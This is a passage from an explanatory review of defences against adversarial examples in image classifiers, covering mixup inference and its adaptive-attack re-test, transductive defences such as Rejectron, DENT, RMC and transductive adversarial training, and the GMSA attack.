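Mixup training alone is a weak defence. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4 brightness levels, it raised a ResNet-101's accuracy from 9.3% to 24.8% under a single-step attack, but only from 0.1% to 0.4% under a ten-step attack. *Manifold Mixup* (2018), which blends the network's internal activity as well as the images, also reports a clear gain against a single-step attack but no significant gain against the multi-step attack PGD.

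Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, therefore combined mixup with adversarial training. Each update of the network has four steps:

1. Compute the loss on blends of clean pictures.
2. Attack the pictures with seven steps of PGD.
3. Compute the loss on blends of the attacked pictures, using the original labels in proportion.
4. Update the network on the average of the two losses.

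| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Single-step attack | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.57% | 43.08% | 0.0% |
| Mixup | 96.75% | 67.37% | 0.73% |
| Adversarial training | 87.68% | 58.13% | 45.13% |
| Interpolated adversarial training | 93.55% | 66.17% | 45.11% |

Adversarial training had lowered clean accuracy by almost 8 points, and interpolation recovered nearly 6 of them without a measurable loss of robustness. The robustness seems to be real, because attacks computed on other networks did less damage than direct ones, and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered accuracy by only about half a point.

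The results were less favourable on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where the interpolated version of the same network kept 41.6% under PGD, compared with 46.5% for plain adversarial training. Interpolation also did worse than plain adversarial training on a smaller CIFAR-10 network when the attacker had a budget of 10 levels rather than 8. *Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that ordinary mixup damages robustness in adversarial training by encouraging linear behaviour.

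### How mixup inference works

In all of this work the network still classified each test picture directly. Pang and colleagues thought that this wasted the linearity, and proposed to use it at test time. To classify a picture x, mixup inference (MI) goes through these steps:

1. Choose a class, then a random clean picture x_s of that class.
2. Form the blend λx + (1 − λ)x_s, with a fixed λ.
3. Record the classifier's scores for the blend.
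4. Repeat this N times and average the scores.

As a formula, with f now standing for the list of class probabilities,

f_MI(x) = (1/N) Σₖ f( λx + (1 − λ)x_s,ₖ ).

In the experiments, N was 30 and λ was usually 0.5 or 0.6, so the image being classified made up 50% to 60% of each blend.

Suppose an attacker has added δ to a cat picture x₀, and the classifier now labels the result a dog. The blend can be rearranged as

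λ(x₀ + δ) + (1 − λ)x_s = [λx₀ + (1 − λ)x_s] + λδ.

The part in brackets is the blend that the defence would have formed without an attack. The perturbation shrinks from δ to λδ, so at λ = 0.5 a budget of 8/255 becomes 4/255. Pang and colleagues call this perturbation shrinkage. The perturbation is also applied to a random blend instead of x₀, the image it was made for, which they call input transfer.

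MI has two basic variants, which differ in the class of the clean pictures they blend with the input. MI with predicted label, or MI-PL, takes them from the class that the classifier first predicted. It blends a clean picture of a cat with other cats, so the result should still look like a cat. But if an attack has made the classifier take the cat for a dog, MI-PL blends it with real dogs, which adds evidence for the wrong label. MI with other labels, or MI-OL, avoids this by choosing at random among all classes except the predicted one. Its drawback is that it blends a clean picture of a cat only with pictures from other classes.

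MI-PL is more useful as a detector. Blending a clean picture of a dog with other dog pictures should hardly change its dog score, whereas the dog score of a cat picture attacked so that it is classified as a dog should fall. Pang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 1,000 attacked ones. The change in score separated the two groups better than the classifier's confidence alone, which did worse than guessing. MI-Combined uses MI-OL to classify the pictures that MI-PL flags as attacked, and keeps the original prediction for the rest.

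### What linearity can and cannot explain

Pang and colleagues analysed an ideal mixup-trained classifier. On clean pictures and their blends it equals a linear function H, which gives each clean picture a score of 1 for its own class and 0 for the rest. A perturbation adds a non-linear term G, which depends on the perturbation and on the picture it acts on:

f(x₀ + δ) = H(x₀) + G(δ; x₀).

Write x̃₀ for the unattacked blend λx₀ + (1 − λ)x_s. The scores for the attacked blend are then

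f(x̃₀ + λδ) = λH(x₀) + (1 − λ)H(x_s) + G(λδ; x̃₀).

The two mechanisms correspond to two parts of the change in G:

G(δ; x₀) − G(λδ; x̃₀) = [G(δ; x₀) − G(δ; x̃₀)] + [G(δ; x̃₀) − G(λδ; x̃₀)].

The first bracketed term represents input transfer, which applies the same perturbation to a different picture. The second represents shrinkage, which applies a smaller perturbation to the same blend.

Take ten classes and λ = 0.5, and start with a clean cat under MI-OL. Half of every blend is the cat, which contributes 0.5 to the cat score. The other half is spread evenly over the nine remaining classes, so each of them averages 0.5/9, or about 0.056. The cat wins easily. With L classes, the true class wins if

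λ > (1 − λ)/(L − 1), which is the same as λ > 1/L.

The threshold is 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100, so in theory a defender could dilute the input heavily without losing any clean accuracy.

Now suppose the attacker has perturbed the cat image so that the classifier mistakes it for a dog. After blending, the perturbation adds G_cat to the cat score and G_dog to the dog score. G_cat is normally negative.

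| Average scores, 10 classes, λ = 0.5 | Cat (true class) | Dog | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat, MI-PL | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean cat, MI-OL | 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Attacked cat, MI-PL | 0.5 + G_cat | 0.5 + G_dog | about 0 |
| Attacked cat, MI-OL | 0.556 + G_cat | G_dog | about 0.056 |

(The last column leaves out what the perturbation does to the other classes.)

The choice between cat and dog depends on G_dog − G_cat, which measures how far the attack shifts the scores from cat towards dog. Without MI, this shift has to exceed 1 to change the label to dog. Under MI-PL at λ = 0.5, any positive shift is enough, so MI-PL would be a poor way to label attacked pictures at this ratio. Under MI-OL, the threshold is 0.556, which is still lower than with no defence, so MI-OL helps only if blending weakens the attack by more than it lowers the threshold. A strong attack on the undefended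 classifier can produce a shift close to 2, by taking the cat score from 1 to 0 and the dog score from 0 to 1. Blending would have to remove about 72% of that shift to restore the right label.

Shrinkage alone cannot do this if the classifier responds linearly to the perturbation as well. Let m(x) be the cat's lead over the dog, and suppose that m is linear in the picture, m(x) = w·x + b. The average lead under MI is then

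λ( m(x₀) + w·δ ) + (1 − λ) · (average of m over the clean pictures).

The factor λ scales both the evidence for the cat label and the effect of the perturbation. If the label led by 0.8 and the attack reduced that lead by 1.2, the lead became −0.4. At λ = 0.5, the evidence contributes 0.4 and the attack subtracts 0.6, so the lead is still negative, at −0.2.

The contribution of the clean pictures can change a label, but it does not depend on whether there was an attack. Under MI-OL, it reduces the lead of the class the classifier first predicted by about 0.056. In the ideal ten-class case, this overturns any prediction whose lead was below 0.11 before blending, whether that prediction was right or wrong. Any other gain must come from the non-linear part, which requires the perturbation to lose more than a proportional share of its strength when it is halved or when it acts on a different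 picture.

Pang and colleagues tested both variants on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures perturbed with ten-step PGD, and found that both raised the score of the true class and lowered that of the wrong one. But the attack had fitted these perturbations to the unblended pictures. Fawzi and colleagues had found that networks are fragile in many of the same directions around different pictures, so a perturbation may still work when the picture under it changes. An attacker who knows about the blending can also look for perturbations that work on blended pictures.

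Real networks are also only roughly linear. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) measured the departure from linearity in networks that identify people, as part of a study of model inversion, an attack that reconstructs training pictures from a model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when a network's scores match the mixing ratio exactly, was 2.23 for an ordinarily trained network and well below 1 for a mixup-trained one. The mixup-trained network still gave roughly a third of its probability to people in neither picture. Pang and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their theory and actual networks, and suggest training with mixup for longer or using the same λ in training and testing.

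### The comparison with local transformations

Most test-time defences can trade clean accuracy for resistance to precomputed perturbations, for example by adding more noise, so a fair comparison has to hold one of the two roughly fixed. Pang and colleagues tuned each defence to a similar clean accuracy and ran each 30 times per picture on the same ResNet-50, which was trained with interpolated adversarial training. The local defences were Gaussian noise, random rotation by up to 30 degrees, and two kinds of random cropping adapted from Xie and colleagues and from Guo and colleagues. They attacked 1,000 test pictures using PGD with 200 steps and a budget of 8/255, computed on the static network.

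| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, oblivious attack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, oblivious attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (static network) | 89.7% | 42.5% | 64.7% | 24.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 84.7% | 53.5% | 60.4% | 31.4% |
| Random rotation | 83.4% | 55.9% | 62.6% | 32.1% |
| Cropping, after Xie and colleagues | 82.1% | 57.9% | 62.1% | 41.3% |
| Cropping, after Guo and colleagues | 83.9% | 60.3% | 61.5% | 33.3% |
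| MI-OL | 84.2% | 63.3% | 62.0% | 42.5% |

MI-OL scored highest on both datasets, but every defence in the table, including plain noise, beat the static network by a wide margin. On CIFAR-10, MI-OL gained 20.8 points over the static network and the better form of cropping gained 17.8, so most of the gain didn't require other photographs. MI-OL led the best local defence by 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100, and with 1,000 pictures the CIFAR-100 lead could easily be chance.

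The theory had predicted no loss of clean accuracy at λ = 0.6, but MI-OL lowered it by 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training had already reduced clean accuracy before MI-OL was applied. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 with mixup training alone had a clean accuracy of 93.8%, nearly 10 points higher than the network with both adversarial training and MI-OL.

MI-OL was less successful on that mixup-only network, where it raised oblivious robust accuracy from 3.1% to 18.3%. The cropping of Guo and colleagues reached 28.3% with almost the same clean accuracy as MI-OL, and MI-Combined reached 30.7%. MI-Combined's clean accuracy was 82.9%, a point lower than when MI-OL was applied to every picture. Since MI-Combined keeps the original prediction unless MI-PL flags the picture, the gate must have flagged many clean pictures by mistake.

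Pang and colleagues also tried MI-OL on networks that had never trained on blends. With ordinary training, it reached 6.1% accuracy under the oblivious attack, a third of what it reached with mixup, and 81.6% on clean images, compared with 83.9% with mixup. With plain adversarial training, its robust accuracy was 55.1% and its clean accuracy 81.2%, compared with 63.3% and 84.2% with interpolated adversarial training. They concluded that MI uses the linearity and does more than add randomness.

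The results for the ordinary network support this better than those for the adversarially trained one. For plain adversarial training they used λ = 0.8 instead of 0.6, which shrinks the perturbation much less. They gave no result for that network without MI, so it is unclear how much MI helped. Both comparisons also used oblivious attacks.

### An attack through the blending

Pang and colleagues ran an adaptive attack, and MI-OL still kept about 57% accuracy on the interpolated network, some 14 points more than the static network. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, were suspicious because this was so close to the accuracy under an oblivious attack, which ignores the defence. An adaptive attack should normally do much better.

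The original paper described the attack in two different ways. Its appendix described a single run of PGD in which each step averages the gradient over several blends. According to the main text, the attack averaged finished perturbations, each made for a different blend. Tramèr and colleagues read the code and found that it used the method in the main text.

Averaging finished perturbations can leave most of the budget unused. Suppose the attacker prepares 15 perturbations, one for each blend, and brightening a certain pixel helps on nine blends while darkening it helps on the other six. Each perturbation moves the pixel by the full 8 levels, but their average brightens it by only (9 × 8 − 6 × 8)/15 = 1.6 levels. If the attacker instead averages the gradients at every step, and they are similar in size, the average points towards brightening each time. PGD keeps only the sign of that average,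 so the pixel moves a full step each time and ends up 8 levels brighter. Later steps also start from the perturbation built so far, and can correct it where it does not yet work on most blends.

Nothing in MI-OL prevents this. Once the defence has chosen its clean pictures, blending consists of a multiplication and an addition, so the attacker needs no substitute gradient:

∇ₓ f_MI(x) = λ · E[ ∇_u f(u) ], where u = λx + (1 − λ)x_s.

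The factor λ makes the gradient smaller, but it does not affect the sign.

Tramèr and colleagues computed gradients through the whole average, using as many blends as the defence itself and sampling new clean images at every step. After 50 steps of size 1/255, MI-OL's robust accuracy was 43.9%. They did not need to average several of these gradients, as full EOT would. They expected more steps or repeated runs to lower the accuracy further, but did not try either because each step already requires running the network on many blends.

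| Interpolated ResNet-50, CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Static network, clean | 89.7% |
| MI-OL, clean | 84.2% |
| Static network, PGD | 42.5% |
| MI-OL, oblivious PGD | 63.3% |
| MI-OL, original adaptive attack | about 57% |
| MI-OL, attack through the blending | 43.9% |

MI-OL therefore lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points and raised robust accuracy by at most about 1.4 points. The clean and static figures come from Pang and colleagues, who attacked the static network with 200 steps, while the 43.9% comes from Tramèr and colleagues, who used 50 smaller steps. Because the attacks differed, the true gain in robust accuracy could just as well be zero or negative.

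The result fits the linear calculation. At λ = 0.6, blending reduces a perturbation of 8 levels to 4.8. Lamb and colleagues had tested a similar undefended network, an interpolated ResNet-18, and its accuracy was 38.4% at 8 levels and 55.0% at 5. If blending had weakened the perturbation and left the picture intact, MI-OL should have gained around 16 points. This estimate is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that diluting the picture cancelled nearly all the benefit of diluting the attack.

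Input transfer also failed against the new attack. It protects against a perturbation fitted to x₀, but the new attack fitted its perturbation to blends. x₀ also has the same 60% weight in every blend, so the random part is smaller than the word "global" suggests.

### What remains untested

Tramèr and colleagues tested MI-OL, on the advice of its designers, but not MI-PL or MI-Combined, and they used only the interpolated CIFAR-10 network. To defeat MI-Combined, an attacker would have to get past its gate or fool the classifier behind it as well. Pang and colleagues had also suggested drawing λ at random, which would add some uncertainty, but an attacker could average over λ as they would over the clean pictures.

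The larger gap is that neither study tested the local defences against an adaptive attack in the same set-up as MI-OL. The original table compares MI-OL with noise, rotation and cropping at matched clean accuracy, but under an oblivious attack. The re-test is adaptive, but covers only MI-OL. Against an attacker who knows about both defences, MI-OL may still be slightly better than cropping, or it may be slightly worse. Cropping had failed completely against EOT on ImageNet, so there is little reason to expect much from it here, although the network under it is now adversarially trained and keeps around 40% accuracy by itself.

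Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, listed MI among three defences whose robustness might be partly due to uninformative gradients, or gradient masking. They blamed soft labels, which give some probability to wrong classes, as mixup's blended labels also do. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to a class score is the predicted probability minus the label's value for that class, which in a hard label is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Soft labels make these differences smaller, and the loss becomes flat around the training pictures.

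They showed how large the effect can be by training a ResNet-18 on single-step attacks from distant random starting points. Softening the labels alone raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 0% to about 75%. Accuracy rose because PGD stopped finding the adversarial perturbations, not because the network had become robust.

The masking probably explains little of the 42.5% on the static network. It became much weaker when Naseer and colleagues trained on ten-step attacks, and interpolated adversarial training uses seven or ten steps. Lamb and colleagues also found no sign of it in their checks. But the possibility of masking is another reason to treat 43.9% as an upper bound. Naseer and colleagues proposed an attack that could find lower figures by using a second network with informative gradients to guide PGD on the first.

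### Later defences that mix in other images

Few researchers have built on MI since the re-test. *On the benefits of defining vicinal distributions in latent space* (2020) introduced VarMixup, which blends pictures in the compressed code of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to encode and reconstruct pictures. Decoding a blend of two codes can produce something closer to a natural picture than overlaying the two pictures would. But according to *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification* (2021), VarMixup's strongest results against attacks depended on MI at test time. That paper cites the re-test and uses no special procedure at test time, so that its networks can be compared directly with ordinary adversarial training.

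In the master's thesis *Deep Learning Training Procedure Augmentations*, Simionescu (2020) generalised MI to blends of more than two pictures. Training starts with averages of up to eight pictures and moves to smaller groups. At test time, the method averages the input with other random pictures in equal shares, and averages the predictions over many blends. This improved clean accuracy for networks whose training had stopped at blends of two. On CIFAR-100, the larger network's accuracy rose from 74.9% to 79.8%.

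So blending at test time need not reduce clean accuracy if the classifier is used to blended pictures. But the same network reached 81.9% on unblended test pictures when its training ended with ordinary ones, and Simionescu found that blending at test time then lowered its accuracy. A defender who wanted test-time blending would still give up about 2 points of clean accuracy compared with the best available network.

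There is little evidence on robustness. The thesis reports 54.0% accuracy under a single-step attack and 3.22% under PGD, compared with 24.08% and 0.0% for the baseline. It gives the same figures for the training method and the test-time method, so it is unclear which produced the gain. Neither attack was designed to counter the blending, yet accuracy under PGD was still close to zero.

Blending has also been used to detect backdoors, where the attacker tampers with the training data as well as the test picture. The network learns to give a chosen label to any picture that contains a certain trigger, such as a small pattern. *STRIP* (2019) lays random clean pictures over the input and measures the entropy of the predictions. Entropy should be low if the input contains a trigger, because the trigger should keep producing the same label, and higher for a clean input, whose label should vary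 from blend to blend. MI relies on the opposite assumption, that the attacker's contribution loses its effect in a blend.

An attacker who knows about this test can prepare for it too. In one *STRIP* experiment, the attacker added blends of triggered and clean pictures to the training data so that the network would learn to respond randomly to them. The trigger still worked on 99.95% of unblended pictures, and the entropies of clean and triggered inputs became similar. According to the paper, a defender could still notice the tampering because the entropies of clean inputs no longer follow their usual distribution. *MISA* (2021) found backdoored networks for traffic signs and clothing in which the two sets of entropies overlapped so much that there might be no threshold to separate them.

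MI still appears in lists of available defences, including the one in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), which describes these methods as needing fewer resources than training-time defences. Interest in mixup itself has moved back to its use in training. *Confidently Wrong* studies it as protection against model inversion and finds that this protection depends on blending the images and that soft labels alone do not explain it.

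## 2020–2022: learning from a whole batch of test inputs

Mixup inference blends other pictures into the input but leaves the classifier unchanged, whereas a transductive defence updates the classifier on each batch of test pictures before labelling them. This suits services that work in batches, such as an offensive-image detector that runs once a day. It also changes the attacker's problem, because the attacker must alter the pictures before the classifier that will label them exists.

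### The order of play

Chen and colleagues describe one round as follows:

1. The defender trains a classifier F on a labelled training set D.
2. The attacker receives a batch of clean test pictures with their labels and perturbs each one within the budget, which gives the batch U′. The attacker knows F, D and the defender's update procedure Γ.
3. The defender receives U′ without labels and produces an updated classifier, F* = Γ(F, D, U′).
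4. A referee measures the accuracy of F* on U′.

With a static classifier, the defender moves first and the attacker responds. Let L(F, U′) be the share of U′ that F mislabels. If both sides play perfectly, the error is

min over F [ max over U′ of L(F, U′) ] when the defender moves first,
max over U′ [ min over F of L(F, U′) ] when the defender moves last.

Moving last never gives the defender a larger error than moving first, and it can give a smaller one. Suppose there are two possible perturbations and two possible classifiers, each of which resists only one of them. A defender who commits first always loses, because the attacker picks the perturbation that the chosen classifier doesn't resist. A defender who moves last can look at the batch and choose the classifier that resists the perturbation the attacker used.

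Chen, Guo and colleagues make this argument in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) and add that a defender can always ignore the batch and keep the static classifier. For any ε under a third, they also construct two-class problems in which every static classifier has an error of at least (1 − ε)/2, while a transductive one can get below ε. With ε = 0.1, those errors are at least 45% and below 10%. But they built these problems for the proof, and the ideal defender in the formula knows which classifier is best for the batch. A real defender has no labels and sees only the altered pictures, so an update can easily make the classifier worse.

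Training the network after the attacker has chosen the test inputs also keeps random choices, such as the network's initial weights, secret. The attacker can train similar networks but cannot know the exact one the defender will use. Randomised smoothing benefits from fresh noise in the same way, but it doesn't learn from the test images.

### Guarantees in terms of VC dimension

The theory of transductive defences depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how varied the available classifiers are. A class of two-label classifiers shatters a set of points if its classifiers can produce every possible labelling of those points. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. For example, classifiers that label one interval of a line positive and everything else negative can produce all four labellings of any two points. With three points, they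 cannot label only the outer two positive, because any interval containing those two also contains the middle one, so d = 2. Classes with a larger d generally need more training data.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows the attacker to replace test inputs with anything. Spammers, for example, lay large coloured rectangles over explicit images to get them past a detector. The classifier must be able to abstain, because some inputs resemble nothing in the training set. It must also examine the test inputs together. Otherwise, an attacker who finds one misclassified input can submit it a thousand times, and each copy looks normal on its own.

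Their algorithm, Rejectron, works like this:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled training inputs.
2. Look for another classifier c in the same class that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on as many test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which they differ, and repeat the search on the rest.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h to label whatever remains.

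Suppose that some classifier f in the class is always right, and that there are n training and n test inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron then mislabels at most a share ε* of the test inputs, and would reject at most a share ε* of the original, unaltered ones, where

ε* = √( (2d/n) · log₂ 2n ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

With d = 10 and n = 100,000, ε* is about 6%. The error bound holds because f is one of the candidates for c and agrees with h on the training inputs. If h mislabelled more than ε* of the remaining test inputs, the search would therefore find a large disagreement and continue. The bound on rejections holds because Rejectron never rejects a training input, and unaltered test inputs come from the same distribution. This bound does not cover altered inputs, so Rejectron may reject every input if an attacker alters the whole batch.

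Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, consider the more usual attacker with a limited budget, and do without abstention. Their learner picks any classifier in the class that labels each training picture correctly throughout the budget around it, and that gives a single label throughout the budget around each test picture it receives. The clean version of a test picture lies somewhere within that budget, so the classifier gives the attacked picture the label it would have given the clean one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust error is at most

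( d · log 2n + log(1/δ) ) / n.

The transductive bound grows linearly with d. For static classifiers, *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) lists a known bound of order 2ᵈ · log(n)/n. With d = 20 and 10,000 training pictures, the transductive bound is about 3%, while the static one exceeds 1,000 and so gives the defender no guarantee. Bringing the static bound down to 3% would take about a billion pictures. Both are only upper bounds, and a better proof might narrow the gap.

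The linear transductive bound also requires a stronger assumption than the static bound. Its guarantee at 8/255 requires the class to contain a classifier that makes no errors at 16/255, while the static bound requires one that makes no errors at 8/255. The distance doubles because an attacked picture may lie a full budget away from the clean one, and the label must stay constant for another full budget beyond that. If no such classifier exists, the transductive bound becomes twice the lowest error achievable at 16/255, plus a term that shrinks as n grows. If that lowest error were 30%, the bound at 8/255 would be 60% plus that term.

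Both guarantees hold against an attacker who knows everything about the learner, so neither algorithm relies on secrecy. In these proofs, the benefit comes entirely from seeing the test inputs. But the VC dimension of a deep network usually exceeds the number of training pictures, so the bounds give no useful numbers for such networks. Montasser and colleagues suggest a practical version that runs adversarial training on the labelled training pictures and the unlabelled test pictures together.

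### Four defences

Runtime masking and cleansing (RMC), which Yi-Hsuan Wu and colleagues published in 2020, handles one test picture at a time. The defender stores the training pictures and attacked versions of them, all correctly labelled. For each test picture, the defence finds the 1,024 stored pictures with the most similar internal features and trains the network on them a little further before classifying. If the test picture has been attacked, the network may therefore train on similarly attacked pictures with their correct labels. The network keeps its changes from one test picture to the next.

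Defensive entropy minimisation, or DENT, by Dequan Wang and colleagues (2021), adjusts far less of the network. It changes only the scale and shift values in the batch-normalisation layers, which standardise the network's internal activity. Each picture gets its own values. With pᵢ for the class probabilities of picture i, p̄ for their average over the batch and H for entropy, DENT takes six gradient steps to reduce

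(average of H(pᵢ) over the batch) − H(p̄).

Lowering H(pᵢ) makes each prediction more confident, and raising H(p̄) spreads the predictions over the classes. DENT restores the network to its original state after each batch. The formula doesn't depend on whether a prediction is correct, so when an attack succeeds, DENT can also make the network more confident in the wrong label.

Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) were developed for classifiers that must work on a new kind of data, such as sketches instead of photographs. An encoder turns each picture into features, a predictor labels the training pictures from these features, and a discriminator classifies each picture as coming from the training or the test set. The encoder is trained to make the predictor accurate and the discriminator inaccurate, so that test pictures get features like those of training pictures. Chen and colleagues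 tried DANN as a defence by treating the attacked batch as the new kind of data and training a network from scratch for each batch.

URejectron is a version of Rejectron that needs no labels. It looks for pairs of classifiers that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. In its simplest form, it trains a network to tell training inputs from test inputs and rejects any input that is almost certainly from the test set. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters, then mixed capitals into one test set and many copies of misclassified letters into another. URejectron mostly rejected the capitals and copies, and accuracy on the rest was high.

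### The Greedy Model Space Attack

To attack a transductive defence directly, one has to solve a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another:

maximise over permitted U′: L(F*, U′), where F* minimises the defender's training loss on D and U′.

Whenever the attacker changes a pixel, the defender's whole training run changes. Computing gradients through that run is impractical, and BPDA does not help because no simple function approximates the run. It is easier to attack the static classifier, as an oblivious attacker would, and hope that the perturbations also fool the updated one.

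An attacker can also simulate the defence, attack the resulting classifier, run the defence again on the new batch, and repeat. Chen and colleagues call this the fixed point attack and found it weak. Suppose the defence learns to resist whatever perturbation it sees. After the attacker tries perturbation A, the updated classifier resists A but is vulnerable to B. When the attacker switches to B, the next classifier resists it but is vulnerable to A again. The attack can alternate between the two without ever finding a perturbation that beats the classifier trained on it.

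The Greedy Model Space Attack, or GMSA, keeps all the classifiers from earlier rounds and attacks them together:

1. Start with the static classifier F₀.
2. Use PGD to find a perturbed batch that does as much damage as possible to every classifier collected so far. The attacker can maximise either their average loss or the lowest loss among them.
3. Run the defence on this batch, with the attacker's own random numbers, and add the resulting classifier to the collection.
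4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, usually ten.
5. Submit the batch that did the most damage to the classifier trained on it.

In the example, the attacker would have one classifier that resists A and another that resists B, and would need to find a perturbation that fools both. Such a perturbation will probably also fool the defender's next classifier, because adversarial examples often transfer between networks. The method resembles EOT but uses retrained classifiers instead of random transformations, and the attacker has to run the defence again for each new classifier.

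### What was left of the defences

Chen and colleagues ran all of these attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Defence | Clean, static | Clean, defended | Robust, static | Defended, AutoAttack | Defended, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary network | 94.3% | 93.1% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 8.0% |
| RMC, adversarially trained network | 83.2% | 90.9% | 44.3% | 77.9% | 39.6% |
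| DENT, adversarially trained network | 85.7% | 86.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% | 59.3% |
| DANN, against an ordinary network | 94.0% | 89.6% | 0.0% | 66.6% | 5.5% |
| Transductive adversarial training | 87.7% | 88.5% | 45.3% | 72.1% | 54.1% |

On an adversarially trained network, RMC raised clean accuracy by 7.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by 4.7. Over five repeated runs, average robust accuracy fell similarly, from 43.6% to 38.5%. RMC had therefore made the network more like an ordinarily trained one, with better clean accuracy and less robustness. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy had seemed to rise by over 30 points. The attacker in these tests also could not see the network's changing state. When Chen, Guo and colleagues let the attacker see the network after it had adapted to 100 attacked pictures, robust accuracy fell to 16.8% for RMC and 23.5% for an extended version, RMC⁺.

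DENT had almost no effect. The 78.8% comes from running AutoAttack on the defended network, but AutoAttack perturbations computed on the static network had already lowered the defended network's accuracy to 64.4%. Ordinary PGD on the static network lowered it to 59.5% when the attackers chose perturbations that made the static network confidently wrong. This worked without simulating DENT, and GMSA did no better. Croce and colleagues' later study of test-time optimisation also had to replace AutoAttack's weak perturbations in this way. Across seven adversarially trained networks, DENT changed robust accuracy by between −0.6 and +2.4 points and clean accuracy by at most 1 point. Such small gains may not be real, because the test used only 1,000 pictures and the attacks differed between the networks with and without DENT.

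An attacker who can choose the order of the pictures does even better. Chen and colleagues collected up to 256 attacked pictures, sorted them by label and submitted them in batches of 128. Robust accuracy then fell 2.5 to 7.7 points below that of the static networks. A sorted batch contains only some of the classes, and because DENT encourages varied predictions, it probably pushes pictures into classes missing from the batch.

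DANN kept 54.0% accuracy under the fixed point attack but only 5.5% under GMSA, so attacking the whole collection of classifiers accounted for most of the drop. DANN also lowered clean accuracy by more than 4 points.

On pictures of traffic signs, URejectron worked against PGD, but smaller perturbations from Carlini and Wagner's attack got past its discriminator and still fooled the classifier. When the researchers made clean pictures slightly brighter, the classifier labelled 98.9% of them correctly, but URejectron rejected them all. This is consistent with the theorem, which does not limit how many altered inputs URejectron can reject and applies to simpler classifiers. On CIFAR-10, Palumbo and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 14.5% at a setting that rejected nothing, and almost zero at other settings.

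### Retraining for every batch

Transductive adversarial training is the only defence in the table that keeps a substantial gain. For each batch, the defender repeats adversarial training from scratch with new random numbers. The attackers trained ten such networks, used GMSA to find perturbations that worked on all ten, and then tried these on an eleventh. Robust accuracy was 54.1%, nearly 9 points above the static network. Clean accuracy was 0.8 points higher, which may just be normal variation between training runs. The drawback is that each batch needs a full training run, which for this small ResNet-20 meant 110 passes through the training set, with ten attack steps on half of the pictures.

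It is doubtful that the batch itself helps. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to random numbers that the attacker cannot know. Palumbo and colleagues later tested the batch's contribution more directly by training networks with and without an extra loss on the test pictures. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.6% either way, and on MNIST's handwritten digits the extra loss lowered it from 93.5% to 90.0%. An earlier defence by Chen, Guo and colleagues, which matched the features of training and test pictures as DANN does, reached 53.5% on CIFAR-10, about the same as plain retraining.

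If the batch is not needed, the defender could train many networks in advance and use a new one each time, which would avoid the delay but not the computation. In that case, the comparison with the static network is also between a secret network and a known one. In theory, the information in the batch should help, but the benefit in these experiments seems to come from secrecy.

No published attack seems to have lowered the 54.1% further, and Palumbo and colleagues repeat the figure. But few people have had reason to try, and each attempt requires training many networks. Using ten networks instead of one lowered accuracy from about 59% to 54%. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that attacks computed on a copy of a malware detector trained with another random seed still worked on the original, and that training more copies made the attacks almost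 as effective as direct ones. Adversarially trained image classifiers may behave differently, but using more networks could well bring the 54.1% closer to the static 45.3%.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) argues that randomness can make a defence more vulnerable to an attacker who can keep trying. If a perturbed picture fools 40% of freshly trained networks, an attacker who submits it in five separate batches has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The paper recommends that defenders also evaluate a version without randomness, which here would be the static network.

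### Adding the option to abstain

Palumbo and colleagues combined retraining with abstention. Their defence, TLDR, has two steps:

1. Run adversarial training on the labelled training pictures and on the test batch, using the network's own predictions as labels for the batch.
2. Use PGD to search near each test picture for a point with a different label, and reject the picture if the search finds one.

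In theory, a classifier facing perturbations of up to ε should reject any input within ε/3 of its decision boundary. Suppose it gives the right label everywhere within ε/3 of the point a third of the way from the clean picture to the attacked one. The attacked picture is at most 2ε/3 from that point, so the regions of radius ε/3 around the two points touch. If the label is also constant around the attacked picture, it must be the right label. Otherwise, the classifier rejects the picture. The guarantee then requires a classifier that makes no errors under perturbations of up to 2ε/3, instead of the 2ε that Montasser and colleagues need. However, the defender does not know where the intermediate point lies and must allow for every possibility, so the learner may find no classifier that meets its conditions.

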